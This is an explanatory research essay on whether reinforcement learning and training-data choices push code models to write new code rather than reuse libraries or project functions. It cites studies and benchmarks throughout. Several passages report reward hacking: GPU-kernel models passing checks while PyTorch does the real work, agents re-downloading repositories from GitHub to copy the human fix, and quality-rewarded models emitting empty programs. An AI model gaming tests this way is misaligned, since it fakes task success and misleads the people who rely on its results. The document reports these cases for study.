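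The same result follows from a short formula. Let π be the chance that the model uses the library, `p_L` the pass rate when it does, and `p_W` the pass rate when it writes the code. The average score is then

`J = π × p_L + (1 − π) × p_W`

Training adjusts the log-odds of using the library, `θ = ln(π / (1 − π))`, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A small change in θ changes π by π(1 − π) times as much, so the expected push on the log-odds is

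`dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(p_L − p_W)`

With π = 0.4, `p_L` = 0.6 and `p_W` = 0.8, the push is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048, which matches the −4.8 per 100 attempts. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, here √(0.72 × 0.28) ≈ 0.45, which makes the push about −0.11. Other pass rates give different results:

| Situation | π | p_L | p_W | Push | Push after GRPO's division |
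|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own code passes more often | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.048 | −0.11 |
| Both pass equally often | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Library passes more often | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.096 | +0.20 |
| Library passes more often, but the model rarely tries it | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.004 | +0.008 |
| Checker rejects library calls | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.192 | −0.38 |

A habit of avoiding libraries is easier to create than to undo. If each update moved the log-odds by the undivided push, the model in the top row would go from 40% library use to 10% in about 58 updates. But a model that used the library 1% of the time would need about 270 updates to get back to 40%, even if solutions using the library passed 40 percentage points more often than solutions without it. Such a model would try the library so rarely that it would have few successes to learn from.

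This is a toy model. A real language model chooses one token at a time, and its programs often mix library calls with new code. The pass rates also change during training. A language model that mostly writes its own code gets more practice at it, which could raise `p_W` and widen the gap further.

A more general analysis supports the basic idea. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on arithmetic and maths problems that they could solve in several ways. After training, the models used the more successful methods more often, while the success rate of each method sometimes barely changed. Chen and colleagues also worked out where such training ends if it includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. For two options, their result becomes

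`odds of using the library after training = odds before × e^((p_L − p_W)/β)`

They give 0.001 as a typical value of β. At that value, a gap of only half a percentage point in pass rates would divide the odds of library use by about 150, reducing its share from 40% to less than 1%. But the push from such a small gap starts at 0.0012 per update, so a real training run would probably stop long before library use fell that far. Larger gaps are therefore more likely to matter in practice.

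### Three routes to the habit

Reinforcement learning could produce the preference most directly if the model's own code passes more often than code that uses an unfamiliar library. A model that doesn't know a library well may call it with the wrong arguments or fail to install it. Reading the documentation also uses up turns, and Qwen Team penalised its model for running out of them. Training would then teach the model to avoid libraries it uses badly, but not those it knows well that do something difficult. This fits the effort-and-risk view, except that the model has learned the risks of its training environment, so it may keep avoiding libraries in a user's project where they would work well.

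The preference could also come from training tasks that never call for a library. All attempts at a contest problem consist of new code, so GRPO has no library attempts to compare them with. Training on these problems therefore makes the model better at writing code without directly favoring new code over libraries. These problems would cause a preference only if the habit of writing everything spread to tasks where a library would help. That could happen, since the same parameters handle both kinds of task, but the model could equally learn to write everything only when a task looks like a contest problem.

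Finally, tests give duplicated code the same score as code that reuses an existing function. If both versions always pass, training again favors neither, so it doesn't create a preference for duplication, but it lets an existing one survive. Developers who look only at the scores won't notice the duplication, since pass rates can stay flat while duplicated code accumulates, as Ma and colleagues found.

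*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that methods for training models to generate code share functional correctness as the basis of the reward. This basis doesn't account for the extra work of maintaining two copies of a function. So if writing a new function passes even slightly more often than finding and reusing the old one, usually nothing in the reward offsets that advantage.

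### The tasks used in training

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier research on reinforcement learning for code was limited to competitive programming, where code is self-contained and easy to run. Real projects were harder to use because they were expensive to run and many lacked a working environment.

Wei and colleagues at Meta avoided this problem by not running the code. They collected about 11 million pull requests from public projects and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. They gave the model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, and it proposed a change. Its reward was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between its change and the human programmer's, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format.

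Unlike a test, this reward depends on whether the model reused code where the human programmer did. An attempt that calls an existing helper function will usually score higher than one that rewrites it if the human also called the function, but lower if the human duplicated it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different.

They report that the trained model improved on several tasks outside its training, including library use, but their own figures don't show an improvement in library use over the original model. They measured it with the harder part of BigCodeBench, in two versions:

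| Benchmark | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (self-contained functions) | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (I) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (C) | 29.1 | 29.1 | 24.3 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on library tasks only when compared with a version given supervised fine-tuning instead. The score on the benchmark of self-contained functions rose by only about six of 164 problems, which is too few to conclude that training favoured self-contained code. BigCodeBench also measures whether the model's programs work, not whether the model prefers calling a library to writing its own code.

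Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on a wider range of tasks, including many that require libraries. Qwen Team created tests for these automatically, by generating several candidate sets and keeping those on which independently written solutions agreed most. The team reports that greater task diversity improved several coding skills. But the results it presents track scores on in-house benchmarks during training, and don't compare training on a narrow range of tasks with training on a wide one or measure library reuse.

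Even tasks set in real repositories may give a model little practice at choosing between a library and its own code. The Qwen Team made about 800,000 software engineering tasks, many of them by putting bugs into working programs. Fixing such a bug usually means restoring a few lines, so the agent rarely has to decide whether to write a new function or look for an existing one.

Some training tasks are designed to prevent agents from reusing code. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 tasks by removing working features from public projects and asking an agent to write them again. The typical reference solution changed 142 lines. To prevent cheating, Ye and colleagues had another agent search each environment for leftover copies of the missing code, including installed copies of the same project, and rejected any task where an agent could use such a copy to avoid writing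 the feature.

This makes sense for training, since an agent that imports the answer doesn't learn to write it. But in ordinary work, a programmer would hope to find an installed package that already provides the feature. The tests also let the agent choose its own internal helper functions, so it loses no reward by duplicating one of the project's remaining helpers.

During training, the average number of searches and file reads before an agent's first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, whereas one might expect agents to read less existing code if tasks like these taught them to ignore it. Ye and colleagues had left the project's shared components in place, and an agent needs to understand these to write a feature that fits. It isn't clear that the tests rewarded the extra reading, because attempts with more of it passed only 0.7 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be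 chance. Ye and colleagues also didn't measure how often agents called the code they had read. In RepoReuse, agents read almost all of their own earlier functions but left many of them uncalled.

### When calling the library is the easy way to pass

Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards libraries. The clearest example comes from training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. In a typical task, the model is given PyTorch code and has to write a kernel in the Triton language that produces the same result. The purpose is to replace PyTorch's ready-made operations with faster code.

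Models often kept using PyTorch instead of doing the computation in Triton. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show an example in which the Triton kernel only copies data, while PyTorch's `torch.matmul` does the matrix multiplication. The program gives the right answer and contains a Triton kernel, so it can pass the tests and a simple syntax check. Earlier researchers had reported the same problem and found it particularly common in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

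Woo and colleagues compared two specialised models, KernelLLM and AutoTriton, with the general models they were built from, using ten answers to each of 100 tasks. Both produced more of these invalid programs after the extra training than before. Reinforcement learning can't explain all of the increase, because KernelLLM had only supervised fine-tuning, while AutoTriton had both. But the increase does show that training on code doesn't always favour new code over a library. Triton kernels are hard to write and public examples are scarce, while PyTorch is familiar and reliable. In the toy model, this means `p_L` is higher than `p_W`, so training favours the library.

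Agents in Qwen Team's training found another shortcut by reconnecting their copy of a project to GitHub, or downloading it again, to find the fix that human programmers had already made. This continued after the team removed the obvious traces of the fix from the project's history. Copying a finished answer is different from calling a library, but it was also an easier way to pass than writing the code.

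Developers respond to such shortcuts by closing them. Woo and colleagues added a rule-based check and a second language model to judge whether a program really did its work in Triton, and gave no reward to programs that didn't. Their model then produced far fewer invalid programs. Their setup matches the last row of the table, where the checker rejects library calls and the push towards writing one's own code is strongest. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained this way also avoids PyTorch in ordinary projects. It may not, because the training prompt asks for a Triton kernel, so the model can learn to avoid PyTorch only when asked to.

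### Amplifying earlier habits

Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a model already produces, which at first come from earlier training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on maths data that included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. Two sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, solved problems with code, and the third used ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and tracked which format the models used.

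The models quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others. In most runs, this was the format that was most accurate at the start, as the toy model predicts, even if it wasn't the most common. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format. It switched almost entirely to TinyGSM during its first pass through the training problems.

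But the model didn't always settle on the most accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the earlier training data, the model started with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM was again more accurate. Yet the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy fell. The toy model can't explain this, because it treats the two options as separate and their pass rates as fixed. If the same thing can happen with libraries, a model could learn to write its own code even when code using the library would have passed more often.

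Model size also mattered. A model with 150 million parameters ended up answering mostly in TinyGSM's style of code, while one with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data, ended up answering mostly in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language. So the same tasks and data could push a weak model towards writing its own code and a stronger one towards using libraries, or the reverse, depending on what each does well.

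Training can strengthen a habit even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on a set of maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The model already tended to reason in Python-like code without running it, and training with uninformative rewards like these raised the share of answers that used such code from 65% to more than 90%.

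Shao and colleagues attribute this to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how much an update can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20%. The limit never stops a token with a probability of 0.9 from rising, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. But once its probability falls below 0.72, the limit stops GRPO from pushing it down further. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping only restrains the downward pushes on common tokens, so the model's common habits tend to grow.

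If this also happens with code, a tendency to write new functions could grow even when tests score reuse and duplication equally. But other researchers dispute the explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes two alternatives. One is that Qwen had seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that clipping is too weak to explain the effect, which depends instead on the strength of the model. According to the review, the question is still open. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and made some of them worse, so we shouldn't expect the effect in every coding model.

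Training with informative rewards can weaken a model's existing habits. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often in its reasoning, while random rewards had no significant effect. So a model that already imports NumPy for simple calculations might import it more often after reinforcement learning, or less often if plain Python passes more tests.

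### Whether the habit would spread

Self-contained tasks can cause a preference only if what a model learns from them spreads to other tasks. Reinforcement learning can have such wider effects. Wei and colleagues trained their model only to fix bugs, but its score on a maths benchmark rose from 70.9 to 73.7, even after they allowed for differences in how the models formatted their answers. In CodeMidas, agents also read more before editing on benchmarks that were not part of their training. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of changes to real projects, the average number of searches and file reads before the first edit rose from 23.1 to 35.5. This result is more relevant than the maths score because it concerns how a model works, but the habit that spread was looking at existing code, while the argument requires a habit of ignoring it to spread.

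Changing how a model chooses between libraries and new code might require only small changes to its output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. They had the original model write each answer but used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed, which was about 4% of tokens. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Whether a program begins by importing a library or defining a function also depends on a few tokens, and the rest of the program follows from that choice. However, the experiment covered only maths and doesn't show that training changes this choice.

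Practice on self-contained tasks might instead leave a model less able to combine existing functions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 25 small functions that change a string of text, such as one that removes repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names and taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each one does. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to predict the output of either single functions or pairs in which one function takes the other's output as input.

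The model that practised on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three. Practice on pairs raised its accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although it had never practised on chains that long. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle if the model already knew the puzzle's basic steps.

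Using a library usually involves a similar kind of combination, in which the result of one call becomes the input of the next, although predicting outputs is different from writing programs. A model that had practised only on tasks without libraries might be worse at combining calls, and might write its own code because that is more likely to work. By the definition used here, that would be partly an inability rather than a preference, and more practice with libraries should fix it.

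No study appears to have varied the mix of tasks in reinforcement learning and then measured how often the model reuses code. Ye and colleagues came closest to varying the mix when they compared training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 of their tasks, but they changed the number of tasks, not the share that offer a library, and compared pass rates. The argument that self-contained tasks cause a preference for new code therefore rests on the mechanism and on results from other subjects, mostly maths. Testing it properly would take an experiment that changes only the task mix.

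### Rewards that could favour reuse

Training can make models better at using interfaces they don't know. For *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,000 examples of code that had to be updated because a library had changed. The model received the old code and a note describing the library's change, and had to write the new version. The researchers rewarded the model for similarity to a reference answer, not for passing tests, because they wanted to reward the switch to the new interface and not just code that works. A program that avoided the new function would therefore usually get a lower score, even if it worked.

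They then tested the models on a benchmark of artificial library updates, with the documentation in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model without this training. A DeepSeek model improved less, from 59.1% to 63.6%. In a comparison of rewards using a slightly different training algorithm, rewarding only exact matches lowered Qwen's score by 1.2 points, while rewarding partial similarity and checking the syntax raised it by 7.4. These are improvements in ability rather than preference, because each task gave the model the update it had to use. Under the toy model, though, a higher `p_L` would make later training less likely to push a language model away from libraries.

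It is harder to reward a model for looking for a suitable function than for writing a program that passes tests. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) points out that tests can check a finished program but can't show whether an experiment with an unfamiliar function was useful. The researchers instead judged experiments with a second model, a critic, which had access to extra information during training. If training rewards only the final result, a model gets no credit for a sensible search that finds nothing.

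*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent inspects the solutions that pass a task's tests and ranks them by quality. Training then moves credit from the worse solutions to the better ones, keeping the total the same. If the grader counted duplication as a fault, this method could reward reuse.

The toy model gives an idea of how large the difference in reward would have to be. Suppose a passing solution that calls the library earns 1, and a passing solution that duplicates it earns a smaller amount, q. The push becomes

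`π(1 − π)(p_L − q × p_W)`

With pass rates of 0.6 for the library and 0.8 for new code, this favours the library only if q is below 0.75. A mild penalty for duplication would slow the shift towards new code but not reverse it. If developers first raised the library's pass rate to 0.75, through better documentation or more practice, any q below about 0.94 would favour the library.

A reward for reuse could also go wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, reports that models rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty programs or comments, which get high quality scores. Similarly, a model rewarded for every library call could add unnecessary ones, such as using NumPy to average a short list. The reward would therefore have to depend on passing the tests and on whether the existing function suits the task. The review found no well-documented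 study that used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to judge maintainability and then checked the results with independent measures. Until someone does this, we won't know whether such a reward reduces duplication or only teaches models to score higher with the reward model.

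## How the mix of training data could produce the preference

Reinforcement learning builds on habits the model first learned from predicting text. If that text rarely calls the module a task needs but often includes ten lines of code that do the same job, the model will probably be in the habit of writing the ten lines when reinforcement learning begins.

### Rare names in next-token prediction

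In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows similar text in the data. Generic code that appears in thousands of projects therefore gets a high probability, and the name of a module from one private project gets almost none.

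Take the web service that needs a price cache and already has a module called `memo.py`. Suppose the model has reached the point where the caching code begins, and treat each possible first line as a single choice. The numbers are invented:

| First line | `memo.py` not in the prompt | `memo.py` in the prompt | In the prompt, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_cache = {}` | 66.6% | 60% | 97% |
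| `from cachetools import TTLCache` | 33.3% | 30% | 3% |
| `from memo import recall` | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |

Putting the module in the prompt makes the right import a hundred times more likely, because models can copy names from their context, but the right import is still the least likely option. The last column shows the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At low temperatures, a model therefore almost always chooses an option that is only moderately more common in the data.

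A model that chooses the library still has to write the rest of the call correctly. If a function's name consists of four tokens and the model gives each correct token a 70% chance, it writes the whole name correctly only 24% of the time. At 99% per token, as for a very common function, it succeeds 96% of the time.

In *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2023) disguised the pandas library as a private one called `monkey`, changing little but the names. For example, `DataFrame.isin` became `KnowledgeFrame.iscontain`. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote the original call correctly but failed on the renamed one, even when given documentation. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) found a similar gap in 200 snippets from a Huawei project. Four small models invented function names in 12.75% of calls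 to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own code.

In these cases, rare names led to wrong calls rather than new code. The same happened on CloudAPIBench, where Jain and colleagues found that more than half of the larger models' failures on rare functions were calls to functions that don't exist. But those tasks required a specific call, and a rare name could favour new code only earlier, when the model is choosing how to begin. So the same gap in the training data could produce either an invented call or a reimplementation, depending on how much of the program is already written.

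### Single files and whole repositories

Single files rarely include the code behind a call to one of the project's other modules. When a model trains on whole repositories, it can reduce its loss by looking back at that code. This could teach it to use names it has never seen before, as long as they are in the prompt.

The Qwen Team increased the length of its training sequences from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens for this purpose. The team judged that its 600 billion tokens of repository-level data were more useful than single files alone, but gave no figures for the comparison.

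Qwen Team published a test of two ways to cut training data into pieces. The usual method joins the documents and cuts the result into equal pieces, which split 30% of the documents in the test. A cut can separate a function or tool from the calls that use it, so the model trains on calls without the matching definitions. Qwen Team switched to a method that keeps documents whole unless they are too long to fit. The average similarity between the trained model's bug fixes and the correct ones rose from 16.7% to 20.2%, and the share of empty answers fell from 38.9% to 25.0%. The test didn't measure how often the model reused existing code.

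A smaller experiment suggests that repository-level data may matter less than Qwen Team's judgement implies. In *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to handle inputs of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000. They then asked it to complete lines that called something defined elsewhere in the project, and counted how often its line exactly matched the programmer's.

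The model matched about 26% of these lines when the prompt contained only the current file. When the prompt also included other project files, it matched 48.8% if it had trained on related files from the same project and 45.2% if it had trained on single files, so most of the improvement came from being able to read a longer prompt. Some versions trained with no code from other files, only comments or documentation and settings files, and still matched at least 46.8%.

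This was a small model with about a billion tokens of extra training, so it doesn't show what 600 billion tokens would do for a large one. The test also used only lines where a programmer had already chosen to call existing code. Still, of these data comparisons, this one comes closest to measuring reuse, and the gain from repository-level data was under four percentage points.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*, describe two models that didn't use a function in their prompt. The prompt contained a project's own hash function, `_hash_naive`, and an unfinished function that needed to hash some data. The programmer had called `_hash_naive(data[i])`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote `data[i] * 31 ** i`, which resembles a textbook hash formula, and aiXcoder-7B wrote `data[i] * i`. Li and colleagues suspect that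 pretraining is partly responsible, because nearby tokens usually help more than distant ones in predicting the next token. But Qwen2.5-Coder's training included about 300 billion tokens of repository-level data, so a large amount of such data doesn't guarantee that a model will use the functions in its prompt.

More targeted data did change the behaviour. Li and colleagues built 120,000 training examples from 2,000 repositories. Each example included an average of about 12,000 tokens from other files. In some examples, the missing code called a function from another file. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on this dataset, aiXcoder-7B called `_hash_naive`, and it found and called the relevant function in more than 90% of test cases. But in the other examples, the missing code only resembled code elsewhere in the repository. Those examples could train a model to duplicate code by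 writing near-copies of it.

### Examples rewritten to stand alone

Developers also use language models to clean up training data, and some ask the models to rewrite code so that it works without the rest of its project. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) did this for a dataset of public Python files. They removed files with syntax errors or poor style, which cut the dataset from 41 million files to 24 million. They then had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite the remaining code twice, first to improve its style and then to make it self-contained and efficient.

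The second rewrite dealt with outside dependencies by "inlining or satisfying" them. Inlining means replacing a call with the code that does the work, so the training data contains new code where the original had reuse. The average example grew from 548 to 835 tokens. Fujii and colleagues added this step because models trained on the earlier version of the data often imported libraries that don't exist or called undefined functions.

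Training on the self-contained version raised HumanEval scores by five to six percentage points. But HumanEval tests only self-contained functions, so these scores don't show whether the model became less likely to call existing code. The rewrite also improved algorithms and replaced trivial examples, and Fujii and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. No 2025 or 2026 comparison of training data appears to report how often the trained models chose a library over new code.

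The likely effect also differs between public libraries and a project's own modules. The rewriting prompt ruled out dependence on "external variables" but didn't forbid imports, so a self-contained example can still use NumPy but not `memo.py`, which isn't part of the example. Training on such data could produce a model that readily uses popular libraries but rewrites internal code. This pattern is close to what the familiarity view predicts, and it doesn't require a general preference for new code.

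Qwen Team also had a model write synthetic questions and answers based on web documents, and required each question to make sense without its document. This requirement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the answers could still use any number of libraries. But a question that makes sense on its own is unlikely to depend on a private repository, so these examples probably give little practice at searching one.

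### Examples that call supplied functions

If self-contained examples can reduce reuse, examples full of calls should increase it. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, tested this with RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python functions from real projects. The prompt describes the function to write and supplies the project code that the original version used. The dependency invocation rate measures how much of it the model uses:

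`rate = supplied items that appear in the model's code / all supplied items`

If the prompt supplies two functions and two constants, and three of their names appear in the model's code, the rate is 75%. The rate doesn't show whether the model used those three correctly.

Hai and colleagues fine-tuned four models on functions from 1,555 popular repositories, each shown together with the project code it used. They compared the models before and after, supplying the full project code:

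| Model | Invocation rate before | After | Correct at first attempt before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 48.2% | 61.7% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| StarCoder | 58.7% | 69.8% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 60.6% | 69.8% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| CodeLlama | 62.3% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 38.9% |

After fine-tuning, the models used 7 to 13 percentage points more of the supplied code, while their accuracy rose by at most slightly more than one point. This is the most direct evidence that training data can change how much code a model reuses without making it much better at the task. But the fine-tuning examples supplied only code that the original function used, so a model could have learned simply to use all the code in its prompt, which would be a bad rule in a repository with thousands of functions.

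It is less clear that ordinary instruction tuning increases reuse. Hai and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models used supplied code more than base models did, and that base models sometimes reimplemented it. In their fairest comparison, Mixtral used 55.9% of the supplied code before instruction tuning and 59.8% after it. Prompt format made a bigger difference for some models. GPT-4o used 81.4% of the supplied code when the prompt was laid out as unfinished code and 68.2% when it was written as instructions, though its accuracy barely changed. Changing the format can therefore affect reuse as much as fine-tuning on well over 100,000 examples.

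Practice at finding existing code may also help. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on synthetic tasks such as locating a function or searching for its dependencies. The base model's score rose by 25.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, and by 5.1 on Commit-0 Lite, in which agents write libraries. Neither score measures whether the agents called more of the functions they found.

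### Successful sessions and recycled code

Developers often fine-tune a model on recordings of agents at work. Qwen Team used a larger Qwen model to produce these recordings in several harnesses, and discarded those with failed tasks or malformed tool calls. Such a filter can shift the balance between libraries and new code before reinforcement learning starts. In the notation of the toy model of reinforcement learning,

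`library share after filtering = π × p_L / (π × p_L + (1 − π) × p_W)`

Suppose 40% of the recordings use the library, and 60% of those pass, compared with 80% of the recordings that use new code. Keeping only the recordings that pass lowers the library's share to 33%. If a model learns this share exactly and then produces the next set of recordings, the share falls to 27% after filtering, and to 22% after a third round. If both approaches pass equally often, the filter doesn't change the share, and duplicated code stays in the data.

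More careful selection could prevent this. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes checking the individual steps of recordings that have already passed an outcome test. This check could remove a recording in which the agent found a suitable function but wrote its own version anyway, but only if the developers treat that as a fault.

Model-written code also reaches later models through public repositories and company projects. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek builds training tasks from its employees' and partners' coding-agent sessions and from public repositories with enough GitHub stars. An agent probably wrote some of the code in those sessions. The star threshold selects for popular projects, which may use different libraries from a company's private code.

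Suppose people write their own cache in 30% of cases and a model does so in 60%. If the model writes a quarter of the new code, the share of custom caches in that code rises to 37.5%. Training later models on this mix can spread the preference, but it can't alone push the share above the first model's 60%. Exceeding 60% would require further selection for custom code, such as through a success filter or a low sampling temperature.

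Fujii and colleagues found evidence that patterns in model-rewritten code carry over to models trained on it. Their style rewrite used Python's standard lower-case function names. Models trained on the rewritten code scored about ten percentage points lower on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, many of which require unusual function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. The models changed these names to the standard style, so the tests could not find the functions. Fujii and colleagues also warn that rewritten data may reflect the rewriting model's preferred solution strategies, which could include writing new code rather than calling existing code.

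Developers have a good reason to keep training models on model-written text. When Qwen Team used a model to reformat web documents for training, the trained model's score on the EvalPlus coding benchmark rose from 54.4 to 63.1. The team still kept synthetic data to a minimum at that stage, because too much can make a model's answers less varied and overspecialised.

### Varied tool-call formats

An agent uses its harness by sending tool calls, which are short structured messages for actions such as opening a file. Some harnesses use JSON for these messages, and others use XML or a Python-like style. Qwen Team found that training on recordings from one harness improved performance in that harness but transferred poorly to others. Training on SWE-agent recordings helped moderately in OpenHands, while training on OpenHands recordings helped little in SWE-agent.

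Qwen Team trained models on the same amount of data but with different numbers of tool-call formats, up to 21, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats. The team suggests that a model trained on a single format tends to memorise it, while one trained on many learns to follow whichever format the prompt describes. In the team's test of five harnesses, GLM-4.7 followed the required format 100% of the time in one and never in another.

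A tool-call format resembles a library interface because the model has to use exact names and arguments that it may be seeing for the first time. By analogy, training on many differently named versions of the same library might teach a model to read an interface instead of recalling one. Zan and colleagues hoped for a similar effect when they trained models on calls to 31 popular libraries, with the functions described in the prompt, to prepare the models for private libraries.

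A new tool format is only partly like a new library, though. The format mostly changes how the agent writes a familiar request, such as opening a file, while a library may have functions that behave in unfamiliar ways. Harnesses also describe their tools at the start of a session, whereas an agent may have to search for a library's documentation. Most importantly, an agent can't open a file without a tool call, but it can often write its own function instead of calling a library. The result is therefore evidence about whether models can learn unfamiliar interfaces, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to use them.

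### Training cutoffs and the rise in custom code

In Amplifying's July study, the models with training data up to January 2026 wrote more custom code than those with data up to August 2025. The newer data may have caused the difference, perhaps because it contained more code written by agents.

The comparison can't establish this because Anthropic made all five models, so the two with the later cutoff may also share fine-tuning examples, reward methods and other changes that the older models lacked. The three older models also share a cutoff, yet they differed widely in how often they wrote their own caches. Those samples were small, but if the differences are real, something other than the cutoff caused them.

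Amplifying also reports that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made the same choice between custom code and a product on 95% of 248 shared prompts. If the two had chosen independently at their overall rates, they would have agreed about 67% of the time. But even unrelated models would agree more often than that, because some requests nearly always lead to a product, such as Stripe for payments. The two models chose the same tool only 80% of the time, which Amplifying takes as a sign that training data doesn't fix a model's choice of brand.

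If newer public code were the main cause, other developers' models with similar training cutoffs should show a similar rise. Amplifying's comparison with Codex doesn't test this, because it includes only one OpenAI model.

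## How to measure use of interfaces a model has never seen

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which libraries its models saw in training or how often, so Amplifying's results can't show how much familiarity affected the models' choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a library the model can't have seen.

Suppose a researcher invents a small caching library called `tidepool` and wants to know whether an agent will call it. The agent needs access to the documentation, since it can't know the library from training. The task has to be solvable without `tidepool`, or the agent has no choice to make. The tests have to accept either solution, and the prompt shouldn't favor one. The researcher also needs to know how well the agent does with each option. Most existing benchmarks meet only some of these conditions, usually because their designers wanted to measure ability rather than choice.

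### Four ways to get an unseen interface

The library can be one released after the model's training cutoff, a company's private code, a well-known library with its names changed, or one invented for the test. These differ in what they control and in how knowledge from training can still leak in:

| Source of the interface | What it controls | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Released after the cutoff | Exposure, by date | It resembles earlier releases, and later models train on it |
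| Private | Exposure, by access | Employees paste it into AI tools, or it copies public code |
| Known library, renamed | Behaviour and difficulty, which match the original | The model recognises the design behind the new names |
| Invented for the test | Names, behaviour and documentation | The designer, often another model, copies familiar designs |

All four can also leak if researchers publish the tasks and later models train on them.

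### Renamed libraries

Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the renaming design in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*. They took 101 programming tasks for pandas and 101 for NumPy and changed every library-related name by hand. The resulting benchmarks are MonkeyEval, in which pandas becomes `monkey`, and BeatNumEval, the NumPy equivalent. They also reworded the documentation so that models couldn't match it to text from training. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 18.88% of the original pandas tasks on the first attempt but only 1.47% of the renamed ones.

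The functions behaved as before, so the new names caused the fall. But even a programmer who knew pandas couldn't guess that `isin` had become `iscontain`, so a low score is hard to interpret unless the prompt includes documentation. For CodeGen, a much smaller model, documentation for the right functions raised the MonkeyEval score only from 0.95% to 2.14%. The starting code also specified which library to use, so the benchmark measured how well the model could use the library, not whether it would choose to.

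Renaming a library's functions can make it harder to use because the new names are less informative, not just because they are unfamiliar. Patel and colleagues replaced the function names in an image-processing library with either synonyms or random strings. When GPT-4 had only descriptions of the functions, its accuracy on questions about images fell from 52.5% to 48.8% with synonyms and 47.8% with random strings. On a task that involved labelling objects, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 26.3% with synonyms and 24.0% with random strings. Synonyms keep most of the original names' meaning, so they give a better estimate of the effect of familiarity than random strings do.

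Changing names blocks some recall. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave a program's memorised output after its input had changed, and did this much less often when the program's names were obscured. But a strong model that reads the documentation for `monkey`, a renamed pandas, can probably still recognise the library and rely on what it learned about how pandas behaves. Renaming is therefore a better test of whether a model can use unfamiliar names than of whether it can handle unfamiliar behaviour.

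### New releases and changed versions

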